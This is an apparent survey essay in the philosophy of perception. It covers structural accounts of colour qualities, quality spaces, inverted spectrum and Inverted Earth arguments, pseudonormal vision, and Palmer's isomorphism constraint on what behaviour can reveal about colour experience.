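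In *The Structure of Appearance*, Goodman criticised Carnap's quasi-analysis and ordered qualities by whether they match, meaning that they do not noticeably differ. In a row of five greys, for example, each might match only itself and its immediate neighbours. Grey 1 then matches grey 2, and grey 2 matches grey 3, but grey 1 does not match grey 3, so matching is not the same as identity. Goodman counted two qualities as identical only if they match exactly the same qualities, and by this test all five greys are different. The matches also give the order of the greys, because the two at the ends match only one other each.

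However, the test depends on which other greys exist. Without grey 3, greys 1 and 2 would match only each other, so they would count as a single quality. It would be odd if removing one shade could merge two others. Goodman could reply that his test is meant for a complete series, but then we need some other way of knowing that no shade is missing.

Goodman started with qualities and never tried to eliminate them by definition. He accepted that no two qualities have the same pattern of matches, which is weaker than the individuation claim. His system does not require any of the other three claims.

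The American philosopher Austen Clark went further in *Sensory Qualities* (1993). He argued that we cannot define a colour quality by the stimuli that produce it, because physically different lights can look the same and one patch of paint can look different against different backgrounds. On his view, a quality is orange because of its place among the other qualities. We can say that orange lies between red and yellow, then replace "red" and "yellow" with descriptions of their own places, and so on until only relations are left. The result is one of Carnap's structural definite descriptions, with relative similarity instead of railway lines. As with the railway map, the description picks out a single item only if the space has no symmetries.

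Clark accepts the individuation claim. He can also accept that people communicate only structure, but without Poincaré's pessimism, because anyone who learns a quality's place in the structure has learned which quality it is. He thinks a science that explains this structure also explains the qualities, which brings him close to the ontological claim.

David Rosenthal, another American philosopher, developed his *quality-space theory* in papers from "The Independence of Consciousness and Sensory Quality" (1991) to "Quality Spaces and Sensory Modalities" (2015). If a creature can distinguish many surfaces by their colour, we can order the surfaces by how easily it tells them apart. The creature must also have inner states that differ in corresponding ways, or it couldn't distinguish the surfaces. Mental red is the property of the inner states whose place among the others corresponds to red's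 place among the surface colours. Rosenthal therefore infers the structure of inner states from the structure of their causes, reversing Russell's inference from percepts to causes.

In quality-space theory, mental qualities can occur without consciousness. In priming experiments, a coloured disc that people say they did not see can speed up their response to a later disc of the same colour. Rosenthal concludes that the unseen disc produced a state with the relevant mental quality. For the state to be conscious, the person must also be aware of being in it, and he explains that awareness with a separate theory. So even if quality-space theory is right about mental qualities, it doesn't by itself explain why there is something it is like to see red.

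Rosenthal accepts the individuation claim for mental qualities. He thinks other people can know about these qualities, since anybody can test what a creature discriminates. He may not need the ontological claim, because the states that occupy the places in the structure are presumably brain states, and his theory allows them to have other properties unrelated to telling colours apart.

The mantis shrimp has twelve kinds of light receptor, while most people have three for colour. But *The ecological collapse of color* reviews earlier experiments which found that the shrimp distinguishes wavelengths only coarsely. If Rosenthal's theory is right, the shrimp's ability to distinguish wavelengths determines what colour qualities it has, so its twelve receptors are no evidence that those qualities are richer than ours.

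Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, names Clark and Rosenthal as pioneers of an approach that neuroscientists and psychologists have since taken up. He suggests that one attraction of the approach is that a quality space could work like a map. A hiker who measures the angles between three landmarks learns little from the angles alone, but with a map he can work out exactly where he is. Similarly, a few crude reports might be enough to locate someone's experience in a known quality space, and we could then learn much more about the experience than we could from the reports alone. How to do this remains an open question.

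### When does a structure belong to experience?

A program can draw a space for almost any table of ratings. Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, therefore ask what justifies saying that such a structure belongs to experience and is not just a useful way of describing it. They think previous work required only that the structure's elements stand for qualities and that its axioms hold.

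This condition is too easy to satisfy. Kleiner and Ludwig point out that we can divide any set of qualities into two groups any way we like and obtain a valid mathematical structure. For example, we could sort colours by the first letter of their English names, although nobody sees this division in the colours. As in Newman's theorem, a structure is easy to find if nothing restricts which relations count.

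Their proposal is that a mathematical structure belongs to experience only if, for each of its relations, there is some aspect of experience that corresponds to it. An *aspect* is anything we might find in an experience, such as a colour or a likeness. To say what "corresponds" means, they consider every way in which one experience could change into another. An aspect corresponds to a relation if

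- every change that breaks the relation among some items also removes the aspect from those items, and
- every change that preserves the relation also preserves the aspect.

In their example, a person sees a fixed red reference chip with a green chip on its left and an orange chip on its right. She experiences the left chip as less similar to the reference than the right chip is. If the left and right chips swap colours, this relation no longer holds and she no longer experiences it. If the left chip instead turns blue and the right one pink, the relation still holds and she still experiences it. "Less similar to the reference than" therefore passes the test.

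Kleiner and Ludwig propose that this relation puts the colours in a *strict partial order*. This is like the strict order of the cup, the key and the coin, except that it need not rank every pair. So if blue is less similar to red than pink is, and pink is less similar to red than orange is, then blue must be less similar to red than orange is. They assume this for the sake of the example but think only experiments could settle whether it is always true.

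They think the distances in a quality space fail the test, for two reasons. The first is that distances are real numbers, which mathematicians construct from infinite sequences of fractions, and no aspect of experience is an infinite sequence of fractions. But the same argument would wrongly rule out using real numbers for the lengths of tables, which do not contain such sequences either. The second reason is much better. We may experience green as less like red than orange is, but we do not experience two colours as being 0.84 apart, or any other particular number, so the numbers are part of the description and not of the experience.

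Experience may include more than an order, though. In an experiment by Wyszecki and Fielder (1971), which Isaac describes, people saw two lights and adjusted a third until it differed from each of them as much as they differed from each other. If people could see when the three differences were equal, then equality of difference may also be an aspect of experience. That would justify some talk of distance without numbers.

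The definition applies to the experiences of one person. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (Kleiner 2019) adopts the claim about different people, that only the relational structure of experience can be communicated, as an axiom, without arguing for it. Kleiner defines qualia as the aspects of experience that we have no reasonable way of identifying from one person to another, and assumes that we can still identify relations between them.

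Kleiner and Ludwig's definition also raises a problem for the individuation claim. The person with the three chips experiences their relative similarity, but a man who sees only a clear blue sky has nothing to compare the blue with. If blue is the quality it is because of its place among the colours, most of the relations that make it blue are missing from his experience. Clark could answer that blue is defined by how it would compare with other colours if the man saw them. The structure that defines blue is then a fact about possible experiences, and the man need not be aware of any of it.

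### Similarity that does not behave like distance

The distance from London to Paris is the same as the distance from Paris to London. Similarity judgments aren't always like this, as the psychologist Amos Tversky argued in "Features of Similarity" (1977). Most of the people he asked preferred to say that North Korea was similar to China rather than that China was similar to North Korea. Tversky explained this by comparing features instead of measuring distances. If A and B are the sets of features of two things a and b, their similarity is

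s(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

where f measures how prominent a set of features is and θ, α and β are weights. The first term counts shared features, and the others subtract those that only a or only b has. If α is greater than β, the features of whatever comes first matter more. China has more features that people know about, so putting it first makes the similarity smaller.

Eleanor Rosch had found something similar with colours in 1975, when people treated an off-red as closer to a pure red than the pure red was to the off-red. This difference could not appear in Ekman's ratings, because his table has only one number for each pair of colours.

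A defender of quality spaces can say that the asymmetry comes from the question, since somebody who sees two chips side by side does not see one as coming first. Kleiner and Ludwig's relation avoids the problem anyway, because it always compares two colours with the same reference.

Another of Tversky's results still counts against it. He asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49 per cent chose Sweden and 36 per cent Hungary. When he replaced Poland with Norway, Sweden fell to 14 per cent and Hungary rose to 60. Including Norway seems to have made people group the countries differently. If a fourth colour chip could have the same effect, there would be no single answer to whether green or orange is more like red.

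Surroundings affect colour spaces. Tokunaga and Logvinenko, in *Hue manifold*, had people compare coloured papers. Under even lighting, the papers formed the usual circle. When the lighting varied from place to place, they formed a two-dimensional surface like that of a ring doughnut. If a quality space were meant to give each paper a place, this result would show that it fails. Clark would say that the space is for qualities, and that a paper produces different qualities in different light. That answer is reasonable, but it means that no single experiment shows the whole space.

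A different difficulty arises from *The Non-Riemannian Nature of Perceptual Color Space* (2022), in which Roxana Bujack and colleagues reported that people perceive a large colour difference as smaller than the sum of the small differences that make it up. Suppose a light grey differs from a middle grey by 1, and the middle grey from a dark grey by 1, but the light and dark greys differ by only 1.7. Points at these distances form a triangle, so a program that places the greys at exactly these distances would give them a second dimension, though they vary only in lightness.

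The result counts against Fechner's method of adding steps, and against any theory that locates a quality by noticeable differences and then treats their total as a felt distance. It does less damage to Shepard's approach, because the largest difference is still the largest, and a method that uses only order can put the greys back on a line. In 2025 Bujack and colleagues went on to define hue, saturation and lightness from colour differences alone, in a geometry that no longer requires small differences to add up. Structuralists can therefore give up additivity, but they must then explain which distances define a quality, since adding steps and rating differences give different distances.

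Ekman's circle is also based on the average judgments of 31 people, which can hide differences between them. Zimnicki and Rogers (2025), in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, collected comparisons of 58 colours and made a separate three-dimensional space for each participant. Each person's space predicted the rest of that person's judgments better than other people's spaces or a standard colour space did, so the differences were not just careless answers. The spaces also fell into two groups, one with more distinct categories of colour and the other more continuous.

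If a quality's exact place determines which quality it is, then no two of these participants may ever have had the same colour experience. Few people would accept that merely because one person rates turquoise a little closer to green. A structuralist can say instead that two people's qualities are the same if their places correspond closely enough. This is sensible, since Isaac reports that Wright and his students agreed substantially about the general pattern of their steps once he allowed for differences in step size. But "closely enough" is not transitive. Anna's red may be close enough to Ben's, and Ben's to Clara's, when Anna's is not close enough to Clara's. Goodman met the same problem with matching greys. Sameness of quality then becomes a matter of degree, which is incompatible with the claim that a quality is determined by its exact place.

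### Does similarity presuppose the qualities?

These problems might all have technical solutions. Another objection is that similarity is the wrong place to start. We naturally say that orange resembles red because of what the two colors are like. Schlick, for example, thought that green lies between yellow and blue by its nature. If the qualities explain the similarities, the similarities cannot also explain what makes the qualities what they are.

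Goodman raised a related problem in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972). Any two things are alike in some respects and unlike in others, so we learn little from being told that two things are similar until we know in what respect. A pale pink and a pale green are alike in lightness but not in hue. If an experimenter tells people to judge hue, she relies on their already knowing what hue is. If she just asks for overall similarity, each person has to decide how much lightness counts, and the similarity space built from their judgments partly reflects these decisions.

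Rosenthal has the best reply, because he starts with discrimination. We can observe whether a pigeon pecks at the red disc and not at the green one without knowing what the discs look like to the pigeon. The tests also don't require anyone to understand the word "similar". He can therefore construct the quality space without presupposing the sensory qualities.

He still needs the qualities to explain the pigeon's success, but this is not circular, because something can be identified by its effects and still explain them. Nineteenth-century biologists identified hereditary factors by the patterns in which peas inherited their colour, and those factors did explain the patterns. Later biologists found that the factors were stretches of DNA.

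The comparison with genes helps Rosenthal answer the charge of circularity, but it gives less support to the ontological claim that a quality's place in a quality space makes it the quality it is. Genes turned out to have a chemical composition that nobody could have learned from the pattern of inheritance. Similarly, a place in a quality space may identify a quality, as a seat number identifies somebody in a theatre, without making it what it is. Clark and Rosenthal need a reason to think that a different quality could not have occupied the same place. Similarity judgments cannot provide one, because they would be the same whichever quality occupied it.

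## Inverted colour experience and functional definitions, 1975–1996

Whether a different quality could have occupied red's place among the colours became an important question for functionalists in the 1970s. *Functionalists* define a mental state by its typical causes, its effects on behaviour and its relations to other mental states. They define pain, for example, as the state that bodily damage tends to cause and that tends to make people wince and want it to stop.

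A functional definition picks out a state by its place in a structure. This structure is larger than a quality space because it also includes the things people see and what they do as a result. If two people could match in all these respects and still have inverted colour experiences, functionalists would have left something out. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor raised this objection in 1972, along with a more extreme case in which a state has all the causes and effects of pain but doesn't feel like anything.

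Block and Fodor suggested that functionalists might say that how a state feels is irrelevant to whether it is pain. Shoemaker (1975), in *Functionalism and Qualia*, pointed out that this doesn't remove the problem. A person could still have a sensation that feels exactly like their last headache, and how the sensation feels can't be irrelevant to whether they are in that state.

### What functionalists can define

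Shoemaker thought that functionalists could define likeness between experiences by its effect on beliefs about external things. A definition that used the person's belief that the experiences are alike would be circular. When somebody looks at two ripe tomatoes, her experiences are alike, and this tends to make her believe that the tomatoes are alike. Likeness between experiences is whatever relation has this effect when a person has both experiences, or has one and correctly remembers the other.

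Shoemaker admitted that this was only a sketch, but it helps with two earlier difficulties. Wittgenstein's remarks suggested that if each person learned the meaning of "alike" by looking inward, nobody else could know which relation he meant. Shoemaker picks out the relation by its connection with tomatoes and paint, which everyone can inspect. This also partly answers Newman, since an arbitrary pairing of experiences would not make anybody believe that two tomatoes are alike.

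Shoemaker also thought any state with the same causes and effects as pain must have some quality or other. Pain makes people believe they feel a certain way, so a state with the same effects would make them believe this too. If such a state could lack all feeling, nobody could tell even by introspection that he felt anything, which Shoemaker considered absurd. He acknowledged that he assumed a causal theory of knowledge, on which we cannot know about a feature that has no effects. Someone who believes in acquaintance, as Russell did, might reply that we are aware of the quality itself, whether or not it has effects.

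If colour experiences could be inverted, functionalists cannot define any particular colour quality, because another could have had the same causes and effects. Defining the quality of seeing blue as the colour quality that isn't the one for yellow, red, green and so on doesn't solve the problem, because defining every quality this way would be circular. Shoemaker thought we could still name a quality by example. He could name the quality he experienced when he saw blue things in April 1974, and if his colours changed places the next day, the name would still refer to the old quality.

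Functionalists can define seeing something as blue without saying which quality it involves. Roughly, a blue thing must put the person in whatever state blue things normally produce in her, and so make her believe that something blue is in front of her. Her colour experiences must also resemble one another as the colours do. Two people whose colour experiences are inverted relative to each other could both meet these conditions when they look at the sky. Shoemaker allowed that particular qualities may be ineffable, in the sense that we can't say what it is to have one without using names for qualities.

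### From one person to two

Shoemaker thought we would have no reason to believe in exchanged colours if we could not detect an exchange within one person. In 1975 he described a man called George, whose colour experience changes in three stages. Suppose we divide the spectrum into six bands, A to F. The table shows how the spectrum looks to George at each stage, with each letter standing for how that band originally looked to him. The order of shades within each band that moves is also reversed.

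| Stage | How the spectrum looks to George |
|---|---|
| Originally | A B C D E F |
| After the first change | F B C D E A |
| After the second change | F E C D B A |
| After the third change | F E D C B A |

After the first change, George easily distinguishes shades on either side of the border between A and B, which he used to find difficult. He also confuses some shades in A with shades in E that used to look very different to him. Other people can therefore test what he tells them after this change, and also after the second. After the third, every band has its old neighbours again, so George judges likeness as he did originally and as everyone else does. Yet he says that each colour now looks the way its opposite used to look.

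The tests alone show only that George's judgments of likeness became wrong and then correct again. The same would have happened if the first two changes had been undone, but then the four outer bands would have changed at the last stage, and George reports a change only in C and D. If he hesitates only over things of those colours, his behaviour supports his report.

In "The Inverted Spectrum" (1982), Shoemaker argued from colour inversion within one person to inversion between two people. His main step, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, is that if a person's colour experience can differ from other people's at some time, "it should be possible for such a difference to exist throughout a person's career". Block's example of a woman who adapts to the exchange of her colours at 18 and later forgets it supplies the intermediate stages. If her colours can still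 be exchanged when she behaves like everyone else, it seems that somebody could be like this from birth.

Some critics, including the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, have questioned the stages that involve adaptation and memory. Once the woman uses colour words spontaneously, her only evidence that tomatoes used to look different is her memory, which may be wrong. After her amnesia nothing seems wrong to her, so perhaps nothing is wrong. But Shoemaker's argument requires only that her colours *could* stay exchanged, so the critics must show that this is impossible or that there is no fact about whether they stay exchanged.

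A more fundamental objection is to the last step, from one person to two. Suppose that Ben's colours change places on Tuesday and Anna's do not. Their experiences cannot match on both Monday and Wednesday, so it seems to follow that two people's experiences can differ. But this reasoning assumes that Anna's experiences either match Ben's or do not. What Shoemaker called the *Frege–Schlick view*, which Robert Stalnaker has defended, rejects that assumption. It holds that it makes sense to compare the qualities of one person's experiences but not those of different people's. The name suits Schlick better than Frege, because Frege's example of the two geometers supposes that their intuitions differ.

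Shoemaker's definition of likeness lends the Frege–Schlick view some support, because it applies only to experiences that one person has or remembers together. Ben can say that tomatoes look to him as grass did on Monday, but he is comparing his own experiences. Shoemaker saw this gap in 1975 and suggested that two people might conceivably fuse into one, who would remember both lives and could compare them. A critic could reply that the result of the comparison might depend on how surgeons joined the two brains. Still, the Frege–Schlick view is difficult to accept in its strictest form, because it implies that even if two people had exactly similar brains, it would make no sense to say that red looks the same to both.

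### Inverted Earth

In *Inverted Earth*, Block (1990) offered an argument he thought better than the inverted spectrum. On Inverted Earth everything has the complementary colour of its counterpart here, so the sky is yellow and fire hydrants are green. The inhabitants' colour words are also swapped, so they call their yellow sky "blue". Scientists knock you out, put colour-inverting lenses in your eyes and take you there. When you wake up, you notice no difference because the lenses cancel out the swapped colours.

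At first, when you look up and think that the sky is blue, you are mistaken. Block argued that after enough years among the inhabitants you would mean by "blue" what they mean, which is yellow, so your thought would be true. He compared this with somebody who can recognise Margaret Thatcher and moves to a place where she has a double. At first this person mistakes the double for Thatcher, but after many years their thought "That's her" is about the double. Block thought your experience of the sky would likewise come to represent yellow, although it would still feel as it did at home.

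Your experience of the sky therefore has a new cause, guides you in dealing with yellow things and represents a different colour, but its quality is the same. Conversely, after fifty years, your experience of a hydrant represents green, as your experience of grass did at home, but the two experiences feel quite different. If Block is right, neither the colour an experience represents nor its role in dealing with coloured things determines its quality. Unlike the woman who changed at 18, you don't have to adapt to a new way of seeing or forget an old one.

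However, this argument affects only functionalists who define an experience's role partly by things outside the body. Those who define it only by what happens inside the body can say that the experience has kept both its role and its quality, because nothing inside you has changed except the lenses. To refute them, Block would still need a case of two people whose colour experiences are swapped.

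Other philosophers think that the quality of your experience would change. Bartlett, in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth*, describes a view on which the colour an experience represents determines its quality, so moving to a place where the sky is a different colour must eventually change how the sky looks to you. Dretske, Tye and Lycan have denied that the qualities of experience depend only on what is inside a person. They have to accept that all your colour experiences could be swapped over fifty years without your noticing. They could say that your memories of home would shift as well, but this would be strange if your brain were working just as before. Like Dennett, they would have to distrust a memory that seems perfectly good.

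### Pseudonormal vision

Block's lenses and Shoemaker's George are imaginary. Nida-Rümelin (1996), in *Pseudonormal Vision*, drew attention to a hypothesis about real people. The eye has three kinds of cone, the cells we use to see colour, and each kind normally contains its own pigment. She used a simple model in which r, g and b are the average responses of the red, green and blue cones in one area of the eye. One channel to the brain carries the difference

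r − g,

which makes things look reddish if it is positive and greenish if it is negative. Another carries

r + g − b,

which does the same for yellow and blue.

Some people who cannot distinguish red from green have the green pigment in both their red and their green cones. Others have the red pigment in both. In either case r equals g, so the first channel always carries zero. According to a model of inheritance that Nida-Rümelin described as widely accepted, different genes cause the two conditions, and one person can have both genes active. Such a person's red cones would contain the green pigment and their green cones the red pigment.

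Suppose that a tomato produces the responses r = 8, g = 5 and b = 2 in a normal eye. The channels carry 3 and 11, so the tomato looks reddish and yellowish. If the two pigments are exchanged, r is 5 and g is 8, so the channels carry −3 and 11. On this model, the tomato should look as greenish as it looked reddish before, and just as yellowish. But a man with this exchange would have learned to call tomatoes red, and he would distinguish colours about as well as anyone else. Vision scientists call such people *pseudonormal*. The geneticist T. P. Piantanida estimated in 1974 that the condition occurs in about 14 of every 10,000 males.

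That figure was a prediction from the model, not a count of known cases. Ross (1999), in *Color Science and Spectrum Inversion*, noted that nobody knew whether anyone actually had exchanged pigments. Finding such a man would not settle how tomatoes look to him. Ross pointed out that Nida-Rümelin assumes the quality of an experience depends only on the person's physiology. Someone who thinks it also depends on what the person is looking at could say that a negative signal means red for this man, and that tomatoes look red to him.

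Nida-Rümelin found this mysterious, because the brain has no information about which pigment caused the signal. She also imagined a person whose cones start producing the wrong pigments in adulthood. Colour scientists would expect that person to report a dramatic change, so we can't simply define a red cone as one that contains the red pigment and conclude that nothing has changed.

This is a good argument against redefining the cones, but it doesn't show what a man born with exchanged pigments experiences. An opponent could say that the adult notices a change because her brain had already learned to treat positive signals as red, whereas his never did. I find Nida-Rümelin's assumption more plausible, since it is hard to see how two brains in the same state could produce different colours. But the assumption is philosophical, and measuring pigments would not confirm it.

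### What exchanged colours would show

If two people's colour experiences could be inverted relative to each other without affecting anything they say, their shared use of "red" would not reveal which quality either of them experiences. This supports the claim that only the structure of experience can be communicated, but it does not show that nobody can name a quality. In a community where many people had inverted experiences, a word for "the quality we experience when we see red things" would fail to pick out one quality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if everyone in our community experiences the same quality, there is no obvious reason why our word should fail too.

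The mere possibility of exchanged colours doesn't establish the knowledge claim either. Someone can know where his car is even though a thief could have taken it. Block thought we do not know whether other people have exchanged colours, but some philosophers regard their biological similarity to us as good evidence that they do not. If Nida-Rümelin is right about physiology, a confirmed pseudonormal man would count against the knowledge claim. Scientists could learn by examining his eyes that tomatoes look to him as grass looks to others, although his judgments of likeness would not reveal it.

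Exchanged colours would be a direct counterexample to the individuation claim, because different qualities would have the same place in two people's structures. A change within one person is not a counterexample. When George says that tomatoes look as grass used to, he reports a relation among his own experiences, which a structuralist can count as part of their structure. Inverted Earth is compatible with a structuralism that considers only relations among experiences, since those relations and the quality both stay the same. The pseudonormal man does challenge this view, but a structuralist might include relations among brain states too. Positive and negative signals might have different effects further on in the brain, which would give his experiences a different place from other people's.

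Exchanged colours would also refute the ontological claim, since two people's experiences would differ in content but not in structure. To do so, the exchange must be possible, not just describable without contradiction. Nobody could have worked out by thought alone that gold has the atomic number 79, for example, but it doesn't follow that gold could have had a different one. Shoemaker granted that human colours might not allow an undetectable exchange, but thought it was enough that a creature who saw only greys could have light and dark reversed. If no creature's colours could be exchanged, that would support the individuation claim but would not prove the ontological claim.

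## What behaviour can reveal about colour experience, 1988 to the present

Philosophers who describe exchanged colour experiences usually specify only a few of the exchanges. In the most popular version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tomatoes and strawberries produce the experiences that grass and cucumbers actually produce, and vice versa, "and so on". Whether anyone could detect such an exchange depends on the unstated details, such as what happens to orange, brown and white.

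The American psychologist Stephen Palmer worked through these details in "Color, Consciousness, and the Isomorphism Constraint", which the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published in 1999 with commentaries by other researchers. He also concluded more generally that behavioural tests can determine somebody's colour experience only up to isomorphism, a limit he called the *isomorphism constraint*. In other words, the tests can show how her experiences are related, but they can't distinguish those experiences from any others related in the same way.

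### Why behaviour stops at structure

The argument for the constraint has four steps:

1. To test somebody's colour experience, we have to get her to do something, such as match, sort, rate or name colours.
2. What she does depends on how her experiences are related to one another and to other things, such as the words she has learned.
3. If we replaced her experiences with others that had all the same relations, she would therefore do the same in every test.
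4. So no behavioural test can distinguish her experiences from the replacements.

One might object to the second step that perhaps red is exciting because of what it is like, so somebody who lost this quality would be calmer in a red room. Palmer could reply that the power to excite people is a relation between the quality and something else, so a replacement that preserves all the relations must excite people too. This saves the argument but makes its conclusion less worrying, because the more relations a replacement has to preserve, the less obvious it is that any replacement exists. If none does, anyone who knows an experience up to isomorphism knows which experience it is.

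Harrison (1999), in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, attacked Palmer at this point. He argued that nobody can coherently specify two sets of experiences that differ in quality but have the same relations, and concluded that such a case is not logically possible. Three tones and three greys seem to be a counterexample, since they can have the same distances between them. Harrison could answer that they match only because we have ignored most of their relations. For example, a tone, unlike a grey, can wake somebody whose eyes are shut. But even if nobody can specify a second set of qualities with all the relations of colour, it doesn't follow that there could not be one. A community of people born blind could not specify what colours are like, but colour experience would still be possible.

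Other critics accepted the constraint but denied that it was a problem for functionalists. Van Gulick (1999), in *Out of sight but not out of mind*, pointed out that functionalists themselves argue for such limits on what we can learn about colour experience from the outside. Shoemaker, for example, thought that functionalists could define similarity between colour experiences but not any particular colour quality.

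The constraint also leaves open which relation orders the experiences, because two structures can be isomorphic although different relations order their items. Suppose that a man sees the scale from black to white inverted, so that snow looks to him as coal looks to everyone else, and coal looks to him as snow looks to them. He still says that snow is lighter than coal, because he learned the word "lighter" from things like these. What he calls looking lighter is what other people would call looking darker. His answers therefore show that some relation puts his greys in the usual order, but not that it is the same relation other people experience. Carnap had made this complaint against Poincaré. By Newman's theorem, some relation with the required pattern always exists, so the tests are informative only if we assume that the man experiences the relation and bases his answers on it.

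Palmer hoped biology could provide evidence that behaviour alone cannot. He thought the most promising experiments would be ones in which researchers change something in a person's brain and then ask that same person whether colours look different. If a drug exchanged a woman's colours as completely as George's were in Shoemaker's thought experiment, she would sort paint chips just as before but could report that grass looked different. Researchers would then know that the drug had altered something in her brain that matters to the quality of her experience.

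To apply this result to somebody else, they would have to assume that his experience depends on his brain in the same way. Palmer concluded that objective knowledge of another person's experience appears impossible, but that is a high standard. Nida-Rümelin made a similar assumption about pseudonormal vision, which seems reasonable, although no behavioural test could confirm it.

### Seven reversals, of which three survive

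To see how many rearrangements of colour would go unnoticed, take a simplified space with three axes. Each shade has three numbers:

- *r* is positive for reddish shades and negative for greenish ones
- *y* is positive for yellowish shades and negative for bluish ones
- *l* is positive for shades lighter than middle grey and negative for darker ones.

The distance *d* between two shades, which represents how different they look, is given by

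d² = (r₁ − r₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² + (l₁ − l₂)²

If we change the sign of r for every shade, reds and greens exchange places. The difference r₁ − r₂ also changes sign, but its square stays the same, so every distance does too. The same holds for the other two axes. We can reverse each axis or leave it alone, which makes eight combinations. Excluding the one that changes nothing, there are seven reversals, all symmetries of this simplified space.

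Real colours fill the space unevenly. The most saturated yellow, such as the yellow of a lemon, is much lighter than the most saturated blue. Lightening a strong blue paint with white or darkening a strong yellow one makes the colour less saturated. Suppose the most saturated yellow is at (0, 10, 3) and the most saturated blue is at (0, −10, −3), while the most saturated red and green are both as light as middle grey. The table shows where each reversal would send the most saturated yellow.

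| Axes reversed | New place of the purest yellow | Is there a colour there? |
|---|---|---|
| red–green | (0, 10, 3) | yes, the purest yellow |
| yellow–blue | (0, −10, 3) | no |
| light–dark | (0, 10, −3) | no |
| red–green and yellow–blue | (0, −10, 3) | no |
| red–green and light–dark | (0, 10, −3) | no |
| yellow–blue and light–dark | (0, −10, −3) | yes, the purest blue |
| all three | (0, −10, −3) | yes, the purest blue |

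Reversing only yellow and blue would require a blue as light and saturated as the yellow of a lemon, which people don't experience. If lemons looked to a man like the nearest light blue that people do experience, they would look pale. He would say that a lemon has less colour than a blueberry, and other people would notice. If light and dark were reversed as well, the lemon would look a dark, saturated blue, which people do experience.

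Other rearrangements also preserve the distances, such as turning the circle of hues. Most of these fail because of how colours seem to be composed. Orange looks both reddish and yellowish, whereas a pure red doesn't look like a mixture of anything, so red can't take the place of orange. A quarter turn avoids this difficulty by moving red to yellow, yellow to green, and so on. But it would put yellow, which is light, in the place of a green no lighter than middle grey.

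Palmer found three transformations of colour experience that behaviour might not reveal: reversing red and green, reversing yellow and blue along with light and dark, and reversing all three pairs. He found that behaviour would reveal a literally inverted spectrum, in which the rainbow runs backwards. This inversion puts blue roughly where orange was, so a person looking at an orange would deny that it looked both reddish and yellowish.

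### Brown, pink and the warm colours

The American philosopher C. L. Hardin had already argued in *Color for Philosophers* (1988) that human colour space is much less symmetrical than philosophers assumed. If he was right, the three remaining reversals would be detectable from behaviour too.

MacLaury (1999), in *Asymmetry among Hering primaries thwarts the Inverted spectrum argument*, argued that an exchange of red with green, or of yellow with blue, would show in the lightness of the chips people choose from a colour chart as the best examples of Hering's primaries. These are black, white, red, green, yellow and blue, which the physiologist Ewald Hering considered basic. Suppose that, in the simplified space, the purest red is at (10, 0, −1), slightly darker than the purest green at (−10, 0, 0). Reversing red and green then sends the purest red to (−10, 0, −1), and the other two surviving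 reversals send it to (10, 0, 1) and (−10, 0, 1). None of these points is the original position of the purest red or the purest green.

This works for an exact symmetry, but a small difference in lightness may be hard to use as evidence about one person. Hardin reported that people with normal colour vision disagree about which light looks purely green, neither yellowish nor bluish, and choose wavelengths from about 490 to 520 nanometres. If a man's best red were slightly too light, we would probably attribute it to ordinary variation.

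Philosophers often mention a larger asymmetry, which is that people can distinguish more shades between red and blue than between green and yellow. This rules out reversing all three axes, because that would require as many shades between red and blue as between green and yellow. It does not by itself rule out reversing only red and green. Because blue and yellow stay in place, that reversal requires only as many shades between red and blue as between green and blue, and as many between red and yellow as between green and yellow.

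Colour categories provide more evidence. Brent Berlin and Paul Kay argued in 1969 that English has eleven basic colour terms: the names of Hering's six colours, plus "grey", "brown", "orange", "purple" and "pink". If only Hering's six matter, all three reversals survive, because each exchanges some of the six, but none survives if the other five matter too. This is why Palmer said that the answer depended on the relevance of certain categories. The next table shows where the surviving reversals would send orange, brown, pink and the pair of warm colours.

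| | Red–green | Yellow–blue and light–dark | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange becomes | yellow-green | purple | blue-green |
| Brown (dark orange) becomes | olive | pale violet | pale turquoise |
| Pink (light red) becomes | pale green | dark red | dark green |
| Red and yellow (warm) become | green and yellow | red and blue | green and blue |

Purple is the only colour in the first three rows of results with a basic English term. So if orange, brown and pink stand out in experience and pale turquoise does not, a person with inverted colour experience would be surprised by where English speakers draw the boundaries between colours.

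However, he might learn the boundaries along with the words. Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, but presumably many speakers of English and Russian see much the same blues. To show that brown is a special case in experience and not just in vocabulary, we would have to ask people to compare colours without naming them. Suppose the difference in lightness between brown and orange is the same as that between navy and a lighter blue. If brown and orange still look less alike than the two blues, the asymmetry is in how similar the colours look. Hardin thought something like this was true. Brown seems to most people to be a different colour from orange, whereas dark blue still looks blue.

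The terms "warm" and "cool" combine a grouping of colours with a link to temperature. The grouping, red with yellow and green with blue, rests on judgements of likeness among colours, and it rules out two of the three reversals. It doesn't rule out the third, which reverses everything and so only exchanges the two groups. The name "warm" wouldn't reveal the exchange either, because somebody whose flames had always looked blue-green would have learned to connect those colours with heat, and would call the same things warm as everyone else.

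A child whose experiences of red and green are exchanged from birth could still learn many colour associations, such as connecting the look of blood with danger. An association would reveal the exchange only if it were innate, and even then it would depend on where the exchange happens. Suppose that the signal red things normally produce in the eye excites people from birth. If the child's colours are exchanged because the pigments in his eyes are, green things will produce that signal, and he may find lawns exciting. If the exchange happens in the brain, after the signal has had this effect, blood will still excite him even though it looks green to him.

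Van Gulick held that the nature of a colour experience depends on such links to things outside colour space as well as on relations within it. On his view, a person whose colours were reversed couldn't acquire new associations while his experiences stayed reversed, because the associations help to determine what the experiences are.

Probably not every association does this, though. Someone who comes to fear red cars after an accident doesn't seem to see a different red. Van Gulick needs to say which links matter, and the best candidates are probably those people can't easily unlearn. For example, strong light dazzles people whatever they have been taught. If light and dark were reversed, looking at the sun would be a dazzling experience of black, and it isn't clear that this makes sense.

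Van Gulick's point also applies to Palmer's *Color Machine*, an imaginary device that judges colours as people do. Palmer thought that such a machine could match the structure of human colour experience without having any experience. His other example, the *Color Room*, was modelled on John Searle's story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules he doesn't understand. Van Gulick replied that neither example supports Palmer's claim. If colour experience depends partly on relations outside colour space, then a machine that only judges colours lacks some of the relevant relations, so its lack of experience would not show that relations are insufficient for experience.

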